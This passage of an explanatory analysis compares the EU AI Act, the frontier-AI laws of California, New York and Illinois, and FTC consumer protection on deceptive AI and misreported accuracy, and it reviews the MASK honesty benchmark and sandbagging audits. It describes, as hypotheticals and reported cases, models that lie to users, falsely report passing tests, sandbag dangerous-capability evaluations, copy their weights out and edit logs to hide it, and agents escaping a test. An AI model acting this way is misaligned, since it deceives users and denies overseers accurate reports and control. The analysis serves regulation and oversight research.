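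It is harder to see how a regulator would use this example. The system would distort the decision of the evaluators who approve its release, while the harm would fall later on users. Article 5 allows for that, because the person harmed need not be the person deceived. But the Act does not generally apply to testing before a system reaches the market, so a company that caught the behaviour in its laboratory and never released the system would have broken no rule. The evidence behind the example is also thin. The Commission cites a 2020 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution by Lehman and colleagues, which shows that such behaviour can arise but not that any product on the market has displayed it.

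The Commission is more lenient about ordinary hallucination. Given the limits of current technology, a generative system that "incidentally presents false or misleading information" may fall outside the ban. This is most likely if the provider has properly informed users of those limits and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive purposes such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely. A hospital chatbot that invents drug doses might therefore not be exempt, particularly if its provider didn't warn users.

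The line between deception and hallucination is not very clear. A footnote in the guidelines describes hallucination as fabricated or incorrect output that the developers did not intend. But the developers of the sales chatbot did not intend its lies either, so the distinction cannot be based on their intentions and depends mostly on the word "incidentally".

A regulator might look at whether a model's errors form a pattern that benefits someone. Suppose two customer service chatbots each give the wrong refund deadline in 200 of 1,000 conversations. The first gives a date that is too early about as often as one that is too late. The second gives a date that is too late in 190 of the 200 cases, so those customers miss the real deadline. Its developer had rewarded it in training for keeping refunds low. Although the error rates are the same, it would be hard to call the second chatbot's errors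 incidental, even if nobody could show what the model represented as true.

### Whether the Act prohibits deceptive AI systems

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) claims in its abstract that the AI Act "prohibits deployment of deceptive AI systems". The introduction describes the ban more carefully, as covering only systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm.

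The claim in the abstract is too broad. The coding assistant from the previous section, which wrongly reported in 300 of 1,000 jobs that every test had passed, deceives its users under the Code's definition. If each false report causes a programmer an hour of extra work, the harm is not significant, and Article 5 does not ban selling or using the assistant. If the programmers were writing software for insulin pumps and the false reports led them to release a faulty version, the ban might apply. Article 5 can therefore allow a system that often deceives people, depending on what they do as a result and who gets hurt.

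The version in the introduction is close to the law but slightly too narrow, because the law also covers harm that is reasonably likely but has not yet happened.

Starace and colleagues are right that the Act allows research on deception. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, or to systems that serve only scientific research. The Commission says the ban does not prevent research such as studies of how people respond to deceptive stimuli. Starace and colleagues think this leaves a gap, since no established framework governs how researchers should build deceptive systems. They propose four risk levels modelled on those of biological laboratories, with outside security audits and notification of regulators at the highest level.

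The exclusion ends when a company puts the resulting system on the market, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company therefore could not rely on it to test a deceptive sales chatbot on unsuspecting customers.

### The hiring assistant under the ban

The software company sells the hiring assistant and the employer uses it, so the ban could apply to either of them. The line "references checked" is false information. If the model learned to write that line because complete-looking notes earned higher ratings in training, the assistant closely resembles the systems the Commission describes, which learn to deceive because deception improves their performance.

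If the model confabulated the line, the software company would rely on the Commission's leniency towards hallucination. But the same false statement in all 1,000 notes is hardly incidental, and recruitment is arguably a sensitive context because the Act lists it as a high-risk use. Careful wording such as "No referee has raised any concerns" might satisfy the accuracy rule in data protection law, but it would not help much under Article 5 of the Act, which also covers misleading information.

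A recruiter who believes someone has checked the references will probably not check them again. If the employer hires 20 people and real checks would have ruled out two of them, the false notes changed the employer's decision in those two cases.

The outcome then depends on harm, so the same sentence could be legal in one workplace and prohibited in another. If the two are office clerks who exaggerated their experience, the employer may waste some money on training, and two better applicants miss out on a job. That can be a serious financial loss, but a regulator would need reason to think that those applicants would otherwise have been hired and that the loss was significant for them. If the two are nurses with invented qualifications, they could injure patients, and that harm would count even though the assistant never deceived the patients.

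The software company's knowledge also matters, although the ban does not require intent. Once customers have told it that the assistant never contacts referees, the company can no longer claim the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

### Why Article 50 does not require honesty

Article 50 requires that people know when they are dealing with AI. Deployers must also label deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. These duties concern where content comes from, so a chatbot that introduces itself as an AI complies with Article 50 even if it then gives a customer the wrong refund deadline.

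The Commission nevertheless sees labels as a way to reduce deception. This makes sense for a deepfake, because a viewer who knows that a video is synthetic is less likely to take it as a record of a real event. Labels help much less with the hiring assistant, because a recruiter who knows that software wrote the note still doesn't know whether anyone contacted the referees.

A label does not exempt a company from Article 5 either. The Commission notes that deceptive techniques can distort people's behaviour despite a notice, and that leaving a deepfake unlabelled may itself be a deceptive technique.

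### California's rule on models that deceive their developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, takes a different approach. It does not prohibit a model from deceiving anyone. Instead, it requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and one type of incident involves deception by a model. The model must meet all of these conditions:

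- It is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- It uses "deceptive techniques", which the law does not define.
- It uses them against its own developer.
- It does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer.
- This happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
- The manner in which it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

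A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

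The deception is reportable even if it causes no harm, unlike the other three types of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. California therefore requires some reports that the EU Code does not.

The law does not mention intent, but "to subvert" suggests a purpose. A developer could argue that a model that confabulated a status report had no such purpose, even if the false report disabled a safeguard. The state could answer that the phrase describes the deception's effect on the safeguard. The state's reading would be easier to apply, since nobody would have to prove the model's purpose.

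Suppose a developer uses a frontier model to maintain its own computers. The model copies its weights to an outside server and edits the logs to hide this from its supervisors. This incident probably meets every condition. If the model instead falsely claimed to have deleted some old files, it would still have deceived its developer, but it is hard to see which control it would have subverted or how the lie would have increased the risk of a catastrophe.

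The narrow exception for evaluations covers tests that try to provoke this type of deception, for example by giving a model both a reason and an opportunity to lie to its developer. The exception would arguably not apply if a model sandbagged in a test of whether it can help build a biological weapon, because that test has a different aim. Even then, the developer would have to decide whether the test was one of its "controls" and whether the hidden ability showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

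A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office of Emergency Services gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

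Every developer of a frontier model has this duty, but the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to those with annual revenues above $500 million, including affiliates. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. By comparison, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion for breaching Article 5.

A company's own staff are the most likely to notice this kind of deception, since it happens inside the company. California protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, for example by failing to report an incident, and they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to review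 these reports.

This rule doesn't cover the hiring assistant's false notes, because they deceive recruiters rather than the model's developer, they don't interfere with any control, and no catastrophe is likely. But the notes could prompt the developer to search its own records and find an incident it must report, such as the same model falsely claiming to run safety checks on other AI systems.

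### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same clause on deception, with the same conditions, and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law.

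Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same clause. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the enacted law's definitions closely track those of the other two states. In the table below, Illinois's deadline trigger and first summary date come from the senate's version.

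| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A finding that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
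| First anonymised summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement about the law, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, also gives the recipients and the 72-hour deadline in Illinois. All three states have a 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

What starts the reporting deadline may matter more than how long the deadline is. A developer can suspect deception long before confirming it. Suppose an automated monitor flags altered logs on 1 March 2027, and engineers need until 11 March to establish that the model altered them. If the flag was enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the report to New York was due on 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 11 March and had until 26 March to report it.

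New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, whereas California wrote its law to reach beyond its borders, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out. New York also exempts universities. Its maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois adds a yearly independent audit for large developers, starting in 2028 in the senate's version. The audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. It does not cover the separate section on reporting incidents. But a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the developer must comply with it. An auditor who found evidence that the developer had ignored a model's deception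 could therefore record this as a departure from the framework.

All three laws also require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. The requirement applies before any incident and does not depend on proof of deception. The laws also prohibit the companies themselves from making certain false statements.

### The Hugging Face break-in

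The July 2026 incident shows how much depends on the word "deceptive". OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had broken into Hugging Face. This means that a control failed and that the agents entered another company's systems without permission, but it does not by itself show that they deceived anyone.

Inferring deception from the escape would require further evidence, such as altered logs or false reports to the test's supervisors. The failure of OpenAI's safeguards to prevent the break-in is much weaker evidence, because the safeguards may simply have been inadequate.

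Article 5 fits the incident poorly. One obstacle is the exclusion for testing. Tests in real-world conditions are an exception to that exclusion, but the exception seems meant for planned trials rather than accidental escapes. A break-in also doesn't necessarily distort a person's decision. If an agent uses a stolen password, for example, the computer accepts it without any human choice. The case would be stronger if the agents had misled OpenAI's staff into letting the test continue, a decision the staff might not otherwise have made. Article 50 would be relevant only if the agents communicated with people who did not know they were dealing with AI.

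Of the three state laws, only California's was in effect in July 2026. The escape looks like a loss of control, but California requires a report on loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to unauthorised access to model weights. California also requires reports of harm from a catastrophic risk, but that means far more damage than an ordinary break-in causes. So unless the break-in injured someone or caused enormous damage, the law required OpenAI to report it only if the agents had used deception against OpenAI.

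Some of the other conditions for a reportable deception seem easier to meet. The agents presumably ran on a frontier model, and isolation from outside systems is plainly a control. The exception for evaluations would probably not apply if the test was meant to measure hacking skill, because such a test is not designed to make agents deceive their developer. Whether the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk is more debatable. The law lists both cyberattacks without human oversight and evading a developer's control, but the risk must also involve mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The state could argue that agents able to escape and attack one company might do far worse elsewhere, while OpenAI could reply that one break-in does not show a risk on that scale.

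If an agent escapes without injuring anyone, its developer may have 15 days to report the escape if the agent hid it, but may have nothing to report if it happened in full view. This distinction is partly justified, because a developer cannot stop an escape it does not know about, but an open escape also shows that the developer cannot contain the model. A similar incident in 2027 would raise the same reporting question in New York and Illinois, where the developer would have less time to answer it.

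### Incident filings and official summaries

Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one on the Hugging Face break-in. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York law and the Illinois senate's version of SB 315 also exempt incident reports from state public records laws.

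No state had to produce a summary of incidents before the end of 2026. California's first is due from January 2027 and will go to the legislature and the governor. It must contain anonymised and aggregated information about incidents the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, without trade secrets or details that would endanger security. The law does not require separate figures for each type of incident. If the summary gave only a total, a reader could not tell whether any of the incidents involved a model that deceived its developer.

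## Reporting a system's accuracy and test results truthfully

Most of what regulators know about whether a model deceives people comes from the company that built it, so rules on deception depend on companies reporting their tests honestly. Several laws punish companies that misreport their results. These laws address misreporting more directly than any law addresses deception by models, partly because a regulator can check a company's statements against the company's files.

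| Rule | Whose statements | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Does fault matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99(5) | Companies answering a national authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | National authorities | It can affect the amount |
| AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models answering the Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | European Commission | Yes, the Commission must find intent or negligence |
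| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Yes, there is a good-faith exception |
| New York's and Illinois's frontier laws | Frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general | Yes, there is a good-faith exception |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Most businesses | Usually an order for a first breach, without a fine | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No |

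### Misleading a regulator under the AI Act

For AI systems such as the hiring assistant, Article 99(5) penalises giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority or a notified body, an organisation that checks certain products before they go on sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) gives the maximum fine as €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. According to *EU AI Act Penalties*, the provision applies only to answers to a request, so a false claim in an advertisement would not breach it.

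A false accuracy level in the instructions for use would not breach it either, because the instructions go to customers. But it would breach the provider's duty to declare accuracy, which carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 3%.

Lying to the authority can therefore add relatively little to the fine a company risks. Suppose an authority questions a provider with a turnover of €2 billion that has declared a false accuracy level. If the provider admits the breach, it risks a fine of up to €60 million. If it lies and is found out, it risks up to €80 million, assuming the authority can fine it for both the breach and the lie. On these figures alone, lying carries a lower expected fine whenever the chance of discovery is below 75%. Actual fines are often far below the maximum, and a company that cooperates can expect a lower one, so the real incentive may be different.

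The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a higher maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, €15 million or 3% of turnover. It uses the same words, "incorrect, incomplete or misleading", for information supplied to the Commission, but the Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The provider has a right to be heard before the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

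"Incomplete" may be the most useful of the three adjectives. If the AI Office asks for every result of a hacking test and the company sends only the lowest of its ten scores, its answer is incomplete even though the score is correct. The replies that OpenAI and Anthropic sent the Commission in November 2026 would come under this rule if the Commission had used Article 91, its formal power to request information.

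### False statements about catastrophic risk

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois bar frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" to anyone, not just regulators, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

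All three laws exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. If a developer's staff said that a model could not help build a biological weapon, and sincerely believed it without ever having tested the model, their statement would be in good faith but hard to call reasonable.

California added this exception while the bill was before the legislature. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York instead broadened its rule. The National Law Review describes an earlier version that banned only "knowingly" false or misleading statements and omissions, and only in documents produced under the law. The current text in the New York State Senate bill covers statements anywhere and does not require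 knowledge, so a developer could now break the rule by carelessly making a false statement.

The subject matter is narrow, however. A developer that exaggerates its model's score on a coding test has probably made no claim about catastrophic risk. A score on a test of weapons knowledge does bear on that risk, and large developers must publish summaries of such assessments and their results when they release a new frontier model. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

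The penalties are also limited. California and New York can fine only large developers for a false statement, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller developers. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Illinois does more than the other two states to check what developers say. The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly puts the clause on false statements in the same section as the duty to have a safety framework, so the yearly audit of that section must also check whether a large developer has told the truth about its risks. The auditor can see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Large developers must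 also publish their test summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims".

### The US test for deceptive claims

Most accuracy claims have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In the United States, they come under general consumer-protection law, in particular Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC explained how it applies the ban in a policy statement of 1983. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if:

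- it is likely to mislead consumers;
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone, or that any particular customer believed the claim. If the company aims its advertising at a specific group, such as hospital managers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The overall impression counts, so a literally true sentence can be deceptive if it leaves out something important. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it advertises that tests show a certain result, it needs tests that show that result.

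Like the definition of deception in the EU Code of Practice, this test is based on the effect on people. But it applies to the company, so it avoids the question of whether a model can intend anything. It may still cover some lies told by a model. If a shop's chatbot tells customers that stock is running out when the warehouse is full, the FTC could treat the false claim as the shop's own, whatever the model represented as true. The test works best for claims that help sell something. It is less useful if a coding assistant lies to a programmer who has already paid for it, unless the company advertised the assistant's reports as reliable.

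### Workado's 98% and Pieces' 1 in 100,000

Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed the tool was over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

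In its complaint, the FTC attributed the gap to the detector's training. Workado said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports the allegation that the company had trained it only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. The FTC could therefore challenge both the accuracy figure and the company's account of how it built the detector.

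The meaning of the 53% figure depends on which texts it covers. On an even mixture of human and AI texts, a coin toss would get 50%. But Inside Global Tech describes the result of roughly half as applying to AI-generated text. In that case, the detector missed nearly half of the AI texts, and the figure does not measure how often it wrongly accused human writers, which could be the more serious error for a student.

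The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its detection products unless it has what the FTC called "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as it claims. The order did not include a fine, but Workado could face civil penalties for breaking it. The case was settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

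Texas had settled a similar case in September 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

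Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertises such a metric, it will explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor check the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

If reviewers check a random sample of summaries and find no severe hallucinations, they need about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. The rate depends on how the reviewers define "severe". If they class one false statement in 100 as severe, a severe rate of 1 in 100,000 means that 1 summary in 1,000 contains a false statement, assuming no summary has more than one. A hospital that did not know the definition could easily think that only 1 summary in 100,000 contains any false statement.

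### When a true figure misleads

The FTC alleged that Workado's figure was wrong for the text most customers would check. A company can also mislead people with a score its system did achieve, most obviously by choosing an easy test set, reporting the best of many runs, or testing a version that customers do not get.

**An easy test set.** Suppose a detector gets 98% of academic texts right but only 53% of everything else. The 98% figure is true for academic texts, but a publisher with one academic text in five would get an accuracy of 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 53%, or 62%. The seller can keep buyers from misunderstanding the 98% figure by stating which texts it tested.

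Language models often give different answers to the same question, so their scores vary from run to run. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of correctly answering each of the 200 questions on a test. If a company runs the test 20 times, the average score will be about 70%, but the best will typically be about 76%. If the company publishes only the 76%, it is reporting a real result, but one that customers should not expect to see again.

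A similar effect occurs when a company counts a question as solved if any one of several attempts is right. A model that succeeds on 40% of single attempts would solve 92% of questions if it had five independent attempts at each one. This is a fair measure if the customer can tell which attempt is right, as a programmer can by running software tests. It is misleading for a medical chatbot, because a patient gets only one answer.

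In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That score ranked second, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that developers could not download. Meta's launch post mentioned that the score came from the experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The released version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it.

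The dispute shows how hard it can be to call a benchmark claim false. Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, and the model it tested did earn the score. Under the consumer-protection test, the claim would be misleading if a reasonable developer who read the post would expect similar performance from the download. The word "experimental" helps Meta's case, but readers could take it to mean a slightly earlier or rougher copy of the same model. The claim was probably material, since developers use rankings to choose models. The false-statement clauses in the state laws would not have covered it, because chat quality is not a catastrophic risk.

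### A sandbagged score reported in good faith

In these examples, the company knows, or could easily find out, how it got the score. That is not true when the model itself lowers the score. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon, and treats a score of 50% as the threshold for serious risk. The model recognises the test, answers badly on purpose and scores 30%. The developer publishes the sentences "The model scored 30%" and "The model is below our threshold for serious risk." Six months later, researchers fine-tune the model and it scores 65%. Further tests confirm that it had been sandbagging.

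The first sentence is still true, but the second was false when the developer published it, even though the developer believed it. The model sandbagged, but it did not misreport anything unless it also made a false statement, such as telling the evaluators that it had done its best, and none of these laws can penalise a model either way.

If the developer had given both sentences to the Commission in reply to a request, its liability under Article 101 would depend on whether it had been negligent. A signatory to the Code must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of sandbagging. If the developer fine-tuned the model before release, read the transcripts and found nothing, it would be hard to call it negligent. If the transcripts included a passage in which the model planned to fail and nobody read them, the Commission would have a good case for negligence. If somebody read the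 passage and left it out of the reply, the information would also be incomplete.

The state laws would probably lead to the same result for different reasons. The second sentence is a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but the developer made it in good faith. Whether the statement was also reasonable depends on the tests the developer ran and the warning signs it had. These laws don't refer to the Code, though a court might well look at what other leading developers do.

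Article 99(5) may be harsher. If a medical software company builds a product on the model and repeats the second sentence to a national authority that asked about risks, it has supplied incorrect information, and the provision does not exempt honest mistakes. The authority can consider the lack of fault when setting the fine, and may decide not to impose one.

Under the FTC's test, a claim can be deceptive even if the developer made it in good faith, but it must also be material to customers. A safety claim can be material, since a hospital might choose a model partly because its developer said it was safe. If the model had instead sandbagged on an ordinary coding test, it would be better than advertised, and few customers would complain.

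So a careful developer misled by its own model will probably not be fined. That seems fair to the developer, but the false sentence may still be on its website. The state clauses ban false statements but do not expressly require a developer to correct one that was reasonable at the time. California allows developers to amend incident reports but does not explicitly require them to. The developer could not repeat the sentence in good faith after seeing the 65% score, and a state could argue that leaving it online amounts to repeating it. A new report is due only when the developer releases another frontier model or a substantially modified version of this one.

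### The seller of the hiring assistant

The company that makes the hiring assistant claims that the assistant ranks 92% of candidates correctly and checks references, and both claims matter to employers.

The second claim is easier to judge. If the company sells in the United States, the claim is deceptive under the FTC's test from the first day, even if the company sincerely believes that the feature works. A reasonable employer would take "checks references" to mean that the software contacts referees, and many employers would pay more for it. It doesn't matter that the customers are businesses, as Pieces' hospital customers were, or why the model wrote the line in its notes.

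The 92% could be misleading even if the company measured it correctly. Suppose the company tested the assistant only on applications from software engineers, and the assistant ranks 75% of nurses correctly. A hospital that relied on the 92% would get about three times as many ranking errors as it expected. This is much the same mistake that the FTC alleged Workado made. The assistant's maker could fix its claim by writing "92% on applications for software engineering jobs".

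The Texas settlement suggests another problem. If the company advertised "fewer than 1 error per 10 candidates", recruiters would probably assume the figure included errors in the notes, but it counts only errors in the rankings. An explanation of how the company calculated the figure would reveal that nobody had checked the notes.

In the EU, the fines for misleading an authority would matter once the high-risk rules apply to recruitment. If a national authority asked how the company had tested reference checks and the company described a test that never took place, Article 99(5) would apply. A small company with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €400,000. Article 101 and the state frontier laws would apply only if the company also developed a model of the kind they cover.

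None of this helps a rejected applicant much. The authorities could punish the company only for claims it made to employers and regulators, which the applicant probably never saw.

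## Testing whether an accurate model is also honest

A regulator that doubts a company's accuracy figure can repeat the test and compare the model's answers with the correct ones, but this cannot show whether the model is honest. To test honesty, evaluators first have to establish what the model represents as true. A large public test has attempted this since 2025, and it found that more accurate models were often less honest. Tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, are much less reliable.

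### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false but intends others to accept as true. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives when nothing pushes it to say something false, as long as that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

Their test has 1,500 examples. Each concerns a fact that evaluators can look up, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

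1. The evaluators give the model a reason to say something false. For instance, they might ask it to write a press statement for a politician who claims to have almost ended poverty.
2. In separate conversations, they ask about the same fact neutrally, three times over. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they conclude that the model has no settled belief.
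3. A second language model works out which claim each answer makes, and a program compares the claims. A statement under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, while a vague answer or a refusal counts as evasion.

The program also measures accuracy separately, by comparing the model's belief with the truth. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 3%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. Scoring with abstention could not distinguish inaccuracy from dishonesty.

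Some examples don't require asking the model what it believes, because its instructions already contain the relevant fact. This is true of 27% of cases in Scale AI's *MASK*, a public ranking based on 500 examples that developers cannot see. An evaluator could test the hiring assistant this way by showing it a log in which nobody contacted a referee and asking for a complete note on the candidate. If the assistant wrote "references checked", it would contradict the log it had just received.

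MASK covers only explicit falsehoods, so the used-car chatbot from the first section, which concealed a crash by making a true statement about the current owner, would pass.

### Accuracy rose with scale and honesty did not

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. The lie rates they list for some of these models range from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Many of the other answers were evasive, and no model in their main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of examples.

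Ren and colleagues then ranked 27 models by the computing power used to train them and compared that ranking with the models' accuracy and honesty. They used a rank correlation, which is 100% if two orderings match perfectly and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation with computing power was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty, so models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate and to lie more. This does not prove that scale causes lying, and the researchers think a model's honesty depends largely on design decisions and fine-tuning.

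An invented example shows why the difference matters when choosing a model. Model A knows 900 of 1,000 facts and contradicts 270 of those 900 under pressure. Model B knows 700 and contradicts 35 of them. For simplicity, neither model has a settled belief about the facts it doesn't know, and neither evades questions about the facts it does know.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
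| Share of known facts contradicted under pressure | 30% | 5% |
| MASK honesty score (share of all examples without a lie) | 73% | 96.5% |
| Known facts stated correctly without pressure | 900 | 700 |
| Known facts stated correctly under pressure | 630 | 665 |

Under pressure, B, the less accurate model, gives more correct answers than A. But if only one question in ten involves pressure, A gives about 873 correct answers per 1,000 and B about 697. A would give fewer correct answers than B only if more than 85% of questions involved pressure. A buyer who looked at accuracy alone would therefore nearly always prefer A, and would get 27 lies per 1,000 questions instead of the three or four from B.

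The honesty score is also flawed, because a model cannot lie about a fact on which it has no settled belief. Suppose a small model C has beliefs about only 500 of the facts and contradicts 200 of them. Its honesty score is 80%, higher than A's 73%, even though C contradicts 40% of its beliefs and A only 30%. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, so the link between scale and lying may be partly due to larger models having more beliefs to contradict. They also calculated lie rates that exclude examples where a model has no consistent belief. These rates avoid the problem and would be better for comparing models of different sizes.

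### Newer models and the settings behind a score

Some later models scored far higher. When Scale AI last updated its ranking, in September 2025, honesty scores ranged from about 43% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.33% in the mode where it reasons before answering. Evasive answers and missing beliefs, which both raise the score, made up about 25% to 35% of responses.

The evidence for 2026 models is thinner. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post about one person's five-week project, reports tests of seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with computing power. Most of the new models also fitted the old pattern on honesty, but two were much more honest than it predicted while also being among the most accurate. This result is preliminary because the post leaves the numbers and the models' names for a later instalment. If it holds, developers can build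 a model that is both accurate and honest, and scale does not excuse them if their models lie.

Developers also use the test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as the rate at which the model knowingly makes false statements that it intends people to believe, and measures it with MASK. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* have sections on "MASK-Rectified" instead. The name suggests a corrected version of the test, whose scores would not be directly comparable with the older ones.

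Even on the same test, the score depends on how the evaluator runs the model. In Scale AI's ranking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% without the reasoning mode and 82% with it. Ren and colleagues raised the scores of two small Llama models by roughly 9% to 12% by adding an instruction to be honest. A company could add such an instruction during testing and then sell the model without it. The choice of examples also matters. Llama 3.1 405B lied in 28% of the examples in the original study and in nearly 39% of those used for the ranking, although differences in the model's version or settings may explain some of that gap.

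### Whether auditors can detect sandbagging

In a MASK test, the evaluator can compare two answers from the same model. Sandbagging is harder to detect because the evaluator sees only a low score and has no record of what the model could have done.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested auditors on models whose real ability the experimenters knew. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, or perform below their ability, unless the prompt contained a hidden signal. The team used the signal to confirm that the ability was still there. The other three models were benign. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

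The first team made this difficult in two ways. It trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so that their mistakes looked ordinary. For example, when asked to count the musical instruments in a list, one model correctly answered 11 with the password but answered 8 without it. The weaker model also got the question wrong, answering 6. The team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using many double negatives or switching languages halfway through an answer, to make benign models look suspicious.

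| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Reading transcripts, varying the prompts, measuring internal activity | The same, plus further training of the models |
| Working time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Benign models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
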